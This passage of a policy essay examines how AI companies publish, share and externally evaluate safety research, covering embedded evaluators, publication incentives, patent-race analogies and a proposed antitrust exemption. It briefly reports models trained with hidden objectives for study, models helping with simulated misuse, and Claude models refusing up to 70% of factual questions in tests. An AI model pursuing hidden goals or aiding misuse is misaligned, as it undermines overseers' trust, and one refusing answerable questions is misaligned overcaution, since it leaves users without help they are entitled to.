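A single investigation can't show which problems are common across the industry. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation and health care collect reports of accidents and near misses so that investigators can study individual cases and look for patterns. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 incidents at major AI companies by May 2026. A company that sees only its own incidents may mistake a problem that other companies share for bad luck.

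### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and admit *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers with roughly the same access as an employee. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments.

Anthropic said it could not share all its safety information publicly because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that information and publish their conclusions without releasing it. Outside access and publication are separate choices, because a company can let METR inspect a secret safeguard, or publish a paper about a safeguard without letting anyone test whether it works.

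OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in late September, but did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

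AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, sets out what such evaluations need. It says evaluators should control what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and be open about their access as well as their findings. It also calls for several evaluators at each company, who would say where they disagreed.

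Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose as its first evaluator, doesn't clearly meet this standard. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR comes closer, since it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

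Evaluators can also leak what they learn. METR (2026) disclosed that an app its staff had built with AI coding tools was exposed to the internet for several days. An attacker stole credentials through it and used up about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The credits were for publicly available models, but a company deciding what an evaluator may take off its premises would reasonably ask about the evaluator's security.

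Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Good evaluators could still make three of the five conditions more likely by questioning the team's approach, finding errors it missed, and making a known fault harder for managers to ignore.

Outside evaluators can't make a trailing developer win the race or make other developers' systems safe. If METR examined the trailing developer's secret method and confirmed that it worked, the leader still couldn't use it. An evaluator that visited both companies would probably have promised each not to share its secrets with the other.

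### Why conclusions alone may not be enough

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify, and that the field first needs much more evidence about what companies are doing and whether it works.

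Her first reason is that companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. She often talks to researchers who read other companies' papers for this purpose. But the documents rarely contain enough detail for another team to repeat the work, so a trailing developer that publishes only a polished summary may get little of the benefit it hoped for.

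Cotra also wants scientists outside the industry to help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than the industry from faster development, so they may weigh safety against speed differently. Her remaining reason is that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether their investigation was careful or lenient.

Two months earlier, Cotra (2026) had discussed a more radical proposal in *Total research transparency would be nice*, in which any researcher could see every AI company's research and repeat its experiments. She wrote that METR lacked such access when it studied risks at four companies. It had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, while the companies decided what to remove, only a few people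 at METR could discuss everything they had learned. When they could talk to others, new considerations came up at once.

An evaluator with an approved list of questions tends to find the problems it already suspected. Employee-like access should help, but a few people inside a company can't bring as many different assumptions to the work as the whole field.

Cotra acknowledges that total transparency would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China. It would also show every competitor exactly how far ahead the others were, which can make some races more dangerous. A trailing developer can help the winner while disclosing much less.

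Publishing its safety plan is a much easier way for a company to give outsiders something to criticise. When OpenAI published its plan, Rob Bensinger of MIRI passed on praise from his colleagues Yudkowsky and Soares, even though they disagreed with the plan. Writing a plan down forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where its staff and others can see whether they fit together. The company can leave sensitive details vague.

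### What to publish, what to show reviewers and what to keep

A developer has to publish whatever it wants other teams to use. This includes reports of methods that failed, as well as general methods and tests in enough detail for another team to repeat the work. Developers should also publish the assumptions behind their safety claims and the main lessons of serious incidents, because people with different experience may see mistakes or patterns that the company and its evaluators missed.

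Outside review is enough when publishing evidence about a company's own system would be dangerous or very costly. This applies to full records of an incident, known gaps in a monitor, test results from unreleased models, and whether managers fixed a fault they knew about. The reviewers should be free to publish their conclusions and to say what they weren't allowed to check.

Work that applies to only one design can stay inside the team, as can half-formed ideas and routine repairs. But if the company relies on any of this work when it tells the public its system is safe, its reviewers should be able to see it.

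A single project may need all three treatments. Suppose a trailing developer invents a training method that makes models deceive people less often. It could test the method on open-weight models from other companies, as Chen and colleagues did, and publish the method and the results. An embedded evaluator could check whether the method also works on the developer's unreleased model. The code that connects the method to the developer's own computers can stay secret, since nobody else has a use for it.

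## What developers publish, and their private reasons for it

The evidence is patchy, but the leading AI companies publish a good deal of safety research, and most of the companies behind them seem to publish less. If they followed the publication rule, the companies least likely to win would instead release most of their general safety methods, and the leaders would hold more back.

### Eighty papers from three companies

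Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites and used a program to search a preprint server for titles with safety-related terms. They included a paper if it could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse and a company had either put it on its website or employed its first author. They found 80 such papers and sorted them by topic. They also judged what a company would gain commercially from each kind of research, but did not try to measure it.

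| Topic | Papers | Commercial reason to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Better training on human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Impresses technical recruits and may help engineers design better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Lets customers use AI where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators |
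| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Weak, because limits on power-seeking could make products less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes products more reliable |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's deep learning) | 2 | Weak, because any benefit is far off |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and safety approvals |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a dangerous trait for study) | 1 | Weak, and may create legal liability |

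They found no papers on AI control or on the dangers of several AI systems interacting, though the method partly explains the second gap. DeepMind had published relevant work on cooperation between AI systems, but the search missed it, for example because a title lacked the right words or the first author worked elsewhere. The count also leaves out research that companies released in other forms, as well as everything they kept secret. Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies keep back more robustness research than most, since describing a defence can help attackers. (Their figures need some care too. Errors in their code made a first version miss some papers, and the corrected text still credits Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although the total is now 19.)

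Nearly two fifths of the papers concern human feedback, which improves products as well as making them safer. Model organisms have the fewest papers in the table. A company that has shown how its own product could deceive people may find it harder to deny negligence if the product later does so. The companies therefore seem to have published most where safety research also helped them commercially. Interpretability fits this pattern less well, because its benefits to products are indirect. We could also explain most patterns after the fact by choosing from a list of incentives.

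Delaney and colleagues thought research on model organisms, interacting AI systems and safety by design might progress slowly without outside support. They were probably too pessimistic about model organisms. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor guide to what companies publish now.

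*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counted 255 company papers, but it used a broader definition, started in 2020 and included Meta and Microsoft, so its count isn't evidence that publication grew.

### Why leaders may publish more

Delaney and colleagues chose their three companies because they considered them the leaders, so their count leaves out xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025 allows a rougher comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each got a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek failed.

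The grades cover governance and risk assessment as well as research, so they are only indirect evidence about publication. The institute also acknowledged that it judged Chinese companies by norms of voluntary disclosure that matter less in China.

Some trailing companies release safety tools. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that other developers can download and use to detect harmful requests and answers. Alibaba released a similar set of models, Qwen3Guard, in September 2025. If a careless developer won the race, it might find either release more useful than a dozen papers, but such tools would hardly show up in a count of papers.

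On this evidence, leaders probably publish more safety research than trailing developers, contrary to what the simple calculation suggests. One explanation is that the calculation considers only whether to publish a finished method, and leaves out how many methods each developer finishes. Suppose a leader completes 40 safety projects in a year and publishes 20, while a trailing developer completes five and publishes four. The leader publishes five times as much, but the trailing developer publishes a larger share of its work, 80% compared with 50%. We can't test the publication rule properly without knowing what companies chose not to publish. Embedded evaluators might be able to count this unpublished work.

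Some companies complete more projects than others partly because they have larger budgets. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies do too little safety research partly because the costs are fixed and come up front, while much of the benefit goes to others. A $2 million study takes 0.1% of a $2 billion research budget but 2% of a $100 million one. If the method already exists, this money has already been spent and shouldn't affect the decision to publish. If a company is still deciding whether to start the research, the cost belongs in c and may be large enough to reverse the result.

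The founders' values may also matter. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for the founders of all three leading companies. People who fear a disaster much more than losing have low enmity, so they should publish more whatever their position in the race. Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell which topics those values would favour, and warned that companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise.

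Leaders also have better access to the most capable models, where some dangerous behaviour appears first. This could explain why they publish more evaluations, but it doesn't explain their interpretability research well. Delaney and colleagues think universities are well suited to interpretability research because it doesn't require the largest models, yet Anthropic wrote most of the three companies' papers on it. They suggest that Anthropic's values and history may be the reason. A trailing developer with the same values could have done similar work on smaller models.

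### What the publisher gets in return

In the publication rule, the developer's only reward for publishing is a safer rival. Real companies may also get something for themselves. If r is the value of these private rewards, the developer should publish if

(1 − p + d)(1 − e)δ + r > d[s₁ − (1 − e)s₂] + c

The leader in the earlier table that would lose ten percentage points by publishing needs a private reward above 0.0375 to do so, on a scale where a safe win of its own is worth 1. A trailing developer with an enmity of 0.9, which would otherwise keep its method secret, needs only 0.0026. A small reward can therefore persuade even a hostile company near the back of the race to publish, while a leader with a lot to lose needs a much larger one.

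However, a company can get the private reward r even if the leader never uses its method, so it may publish research that impresses people rather than research that would help the winner.

*Recruitment* is probably the most valuable reward. In May 2024, Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's lead safety researchers, resigned because he thought safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) suggested that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping its rivals attract researchers. We can't tell from one move how much Anthropic's publications contributed. But papers let outsiders judge the quality of a team, and Delaney and colleagues expect strong interpretability work to help with hiring even if customers never notice it.

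A trailing developer needs this help with recruiting more than the leader does. The leader's models attract applicants, but a company in sixth place has to give good researchers another reason to join. If its new staff raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, that would offset the whole competitive loss in the ordinary trailing case. Some safety researchers will still prefer the leader, because they want to work on the most advanced models or influence the winner directly.

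A reputation for safety may also bring in customers. Such a reputation is usually worth more to a leading developer, which has more sales to protect. But the most informative research can damage it. A company that publishes evidence that its own model is deceptive draws attention to a fault that its competitors may share but haven't mentioned.

AI companies also share a reputation. Trout warns that an AI accident comparable to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, would hurt all of them. A trailing developer would suffer from such an accident at the leader, even though it had no say in the leader's precautions. Publishing safety research is one of the few things it can do to reduce that risk.

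Publishing can also give a company *influence on standards and regulation*. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to develop their own safety evaluations partly to shape the ones regulators adopt. This may be harmless, for example if the tests fit how engineers work, but companies could also design easy tests that look rigorous.

A trailing developer worries instead that the leaders will write a standard only a very rich company can afford to meet. Publishing a good, cheap test gives regulators an alternative. The leaders probably still have the advantage, because regulators are more likely to consult them.

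*Outside improvements* are worth more to a trailing developer than to a leading one. Google DeepMind's competition for unlearning techniques drew entries from more than a thousand teams. Rivals sometimes help too. In October 2023, Anthropic published research on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal signals into parts that are easier to understand. Google DeepMind trained hundreds of them on its own open models. In March 2025, its interpretability researchers reported that a simpler tool was better at detecting harmful intent, and they made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

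Anthropic thus learned about a weakness in the approach from a rival's work. Relative to what it could do alone, a company with ten safety researchers gains more from such help than a company with hundreds.

A record of useful publications may also get a company *better terms in later cooperation*. This reward is stronger for a trailing developer too, because it has less else to offer, while a leader can offer access to its models. But a company can't bargain with a method it has already published, because the leader can already use it. It can offer only the prospect of further work and some evidence that it is a serious partner. To exchange a particular method for, say, the leader's test results, it should offer the method privately before publishing it.

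### Publishing to block a patent

The closest case in economics is a firm that publishes because it is losing a patent race. Gideon Parchomovsky, a law professor, analysed this strategy in *Publish or Perish*. An inventor can patent only something that is new and not obvious from what is already public. If the losing firm publishes enough of its findings, the leader may get no patent, so both firms can sell the product. If it publishes less, the leader may have to accept a narrower patent or do more research.

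Companies also publish to stop others from patenting things they want to keep using. For decades IBM published the *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, a journal describing inventions it had decided not to patent.

In *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (2005), Scott Baker and Claudio Mezzetti study how a firm can use disclosure to prolong a race. A simplified example shows why a trailing firm might want to do this. Suppose a firm gets the patent once it is ten steps ahead of public knowledge. The leader has completed eight steps and its rival five, and the two firms are equally likely to complete the next step. The rival wins only if it completes five more steps before the leader completes two, which has an 11% chance.

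Now suppose the rival publishes its first three steps, which the leader already knows. Public knowledge has moved forward by three steps, so the patent now requires 13 steps instead of ten. The leader needs five more and the rival eight, which gives the rival more time to get lucky and raises its chance of winning to 19%.

A firm trailing in a patent race publishes to hinder the leader. It can publish anything that blocks the leader's patent claims, even if the leader never reads it. A trailing AI developer wants to make the leader's victory safe, so it has to publish something the leader will use.

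An AI company could publish safety research both to slow the leader down and to make the leader's model safer. For example, if it published a test showing that the leader's model was dangerous, regulators might delay the model's release, and the leader might learn how to fix it.

Publishing a safety method can also keep patents from limiting its use, because once the method is public, another company can't validly patent it and charge rivals for using it. Here the tactic from the patent race also serves the safety motive.

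### When companies restrict publication

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that the company considered strategic. They also said the company was reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look bad. Google DeepMind said its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

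A six-month delay matters in a race where the best open-weight models are perhaps three to nine months behind. The publication rule roughly supports an embargo on capability methods for a company near the front, but it gives much less support for suppressing unflattering comparisons. A finding that one company's model is less safe than another's gives competitors little technical help, and customers and regulators have good reason to want it. Restrictions on publishing may also make hiring harder, because many researchers build their careers on published papers.

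OpenAI has faced a related accusation. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, the economist Tom Cunningham wrote in an internal message before leaving OpenAI that the company discouraged publishing research on AI's negative effects. This is one departing employee's view, and it concerned economic research rather than safety methods.

Anthropic limited the use of Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development because it feared helping other developers build powerful AI without comparable safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). A company can sensibly do this and still publish safety research, since it wants its rivals to be safer without making them more capable. But AI agents can now do some safety research, so if the restriction also covers that work, it will slow trailing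 developers' safety research too.

### Sharing among the leaders

Companies can also share safety work without publishing it. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to make it easier to cooperate on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025, the forum's members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

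That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that in some tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while its own reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes. Both companies published their results in August, so outsiders also benefited from an exchange that only these two companies could have arranged.

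In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety coordination with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, said the talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not a broader agreement to slow or stop development.

The companies' rivalry makes such cooperation difficult. In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for staff and public favour, and arguing over who deserved credit for a mathematical breakthrough. At a summit in India in February, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to hold hands for a group photograph.

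### A former employee's argument about trust

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, blames part of this distrust on Anthropic's reasons for racing. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team there and resigned about three months before publishing the letter, which he dated 26 November and updated on 1 December. He argues that people who believe their company is more responsible than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. If they thought better of those competitors, they would find it harder to justify their own speed, so they have an incentive to keep thinking badly of them.

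The same belief would discourage a leader from sharing safety research. In the earlier example, where the rival's safety level was 0.6, the leader could afford to lose about 2.1 percentage points by publishing. If the leader thinks the rival's safety level is only 0.2, the limit falls to about 1.5 points. If it also expects the rival to misuse a safe victory, and its enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as a result, the limit falls to about half a point. (A careless rival may have more to gain from a good method, which would raise the limit again.)

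Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. A falling loss shows that a company's basic training is improving, and he says AI companies guard these figures more closely than almost anything else. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, dates the release to 22 November. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", and OpenAI made it with no assurance that its competitors would do the same.

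This is information about progress, not a safety method. If companies could see how fast the others were improving, it could help them agree on a common pace, but they may also take more risks if they discover that they are very close. Zarkesh recognises that OpenAI may also have had a private reason, because it may expect to do well under a limit based on perplexity. He calls the measure only a very rough guide to how much harm a model could do, because later training and safety filters change how the model behaves.

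According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, Amodei has defended Anthropic's approach as a "race to the top", in which the leaders' safety advances eventually spread to everyone else. Zarkesh replies that a company can't easily lead by example after alienating the people it wants to influence.

He is probably right about agreements on pace, because each company has to trust the others to keep to the spirit of the deal. Published research depends less on trust. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers could test sparse autoencoders themselves, regardless of what Anthropic thought of their employer.

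### Antitrust law and the proposed exemption

Private cooperation between competitors can also break antitrust law. If three companies agree on a safety threshold that a new model must meet before release, they may prevent a disaster but may also keep a fourth company's product off the market. American courts usually judge such agreements by their effect on competition, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a sincere concern for safety would not be enough to make them legal.

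Companies have had little official guidance on how far they can cooperate with competitors. In December 2024, the US government withdrew its guidelines on such cooperation, which had described some kinds it would normally not challenge. Officials asked for comments on new guidelines in early 2026 but, according to AI Central, had not issued any after the comment period closed in May.

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the US Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would create a limited exemption. A companion bill with co-sponsors from both parties reached the House of Representatives the same day, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026).

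The exemption would cover information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. Companies could also coordinate limited delays or restrictions to deal with these risks. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises bills, says that in return they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing and accept limits on how they used the information. Courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or made AI less secure. The bill would leave the rules against price-fixing and monopolisation in place, according to The Reporter's *Sen. Banks introduce bill to help American AI companies combat Chinese espionage*.

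Supporters quoted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) say uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from working together. One of them, from the campaign group Encode AI, said companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if they had a clear exemption. Lehane, however, said OpenAI didn't need a waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both views could be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies do. Telling a rival about a flaw in a monitor seems much less likely to harm competition than agreeing to hold back a product.

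The exemption was not yet law at the beginning of December 2026. In September, a source told Bloomberg that lawmakers had put it into the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Congress was still negotiating the bill's contents. Lawmakers hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. If the exemption doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

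Uncertainty about antitrust law gives a developer another reason to publish. A company that publishes a safety method on its own needs no agreement with its competitors, and companies that are behind can use the method as easily as the leader. Antitrust problems are more likely when a few companies share the method only among themselves or make adopting it a condition for releasing a product.

Private arrangements can easily leave out trailing developers. The three companies in the September talks were all leaders. If another developer won, it would have built its system without whatever those three had shared. A trailing developer outside the group also has no chance to offer its own methods or object to a standard it can't afford to meet.

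Chinese companies are in an even weaker position. The proposed exemption would help American companies defend themselves against Chinese rivals, so Moonshot and DeepSeek are very unlikely to be invited. If either wants a leading American company to use its safety research, it will almost certainly have to publish it.
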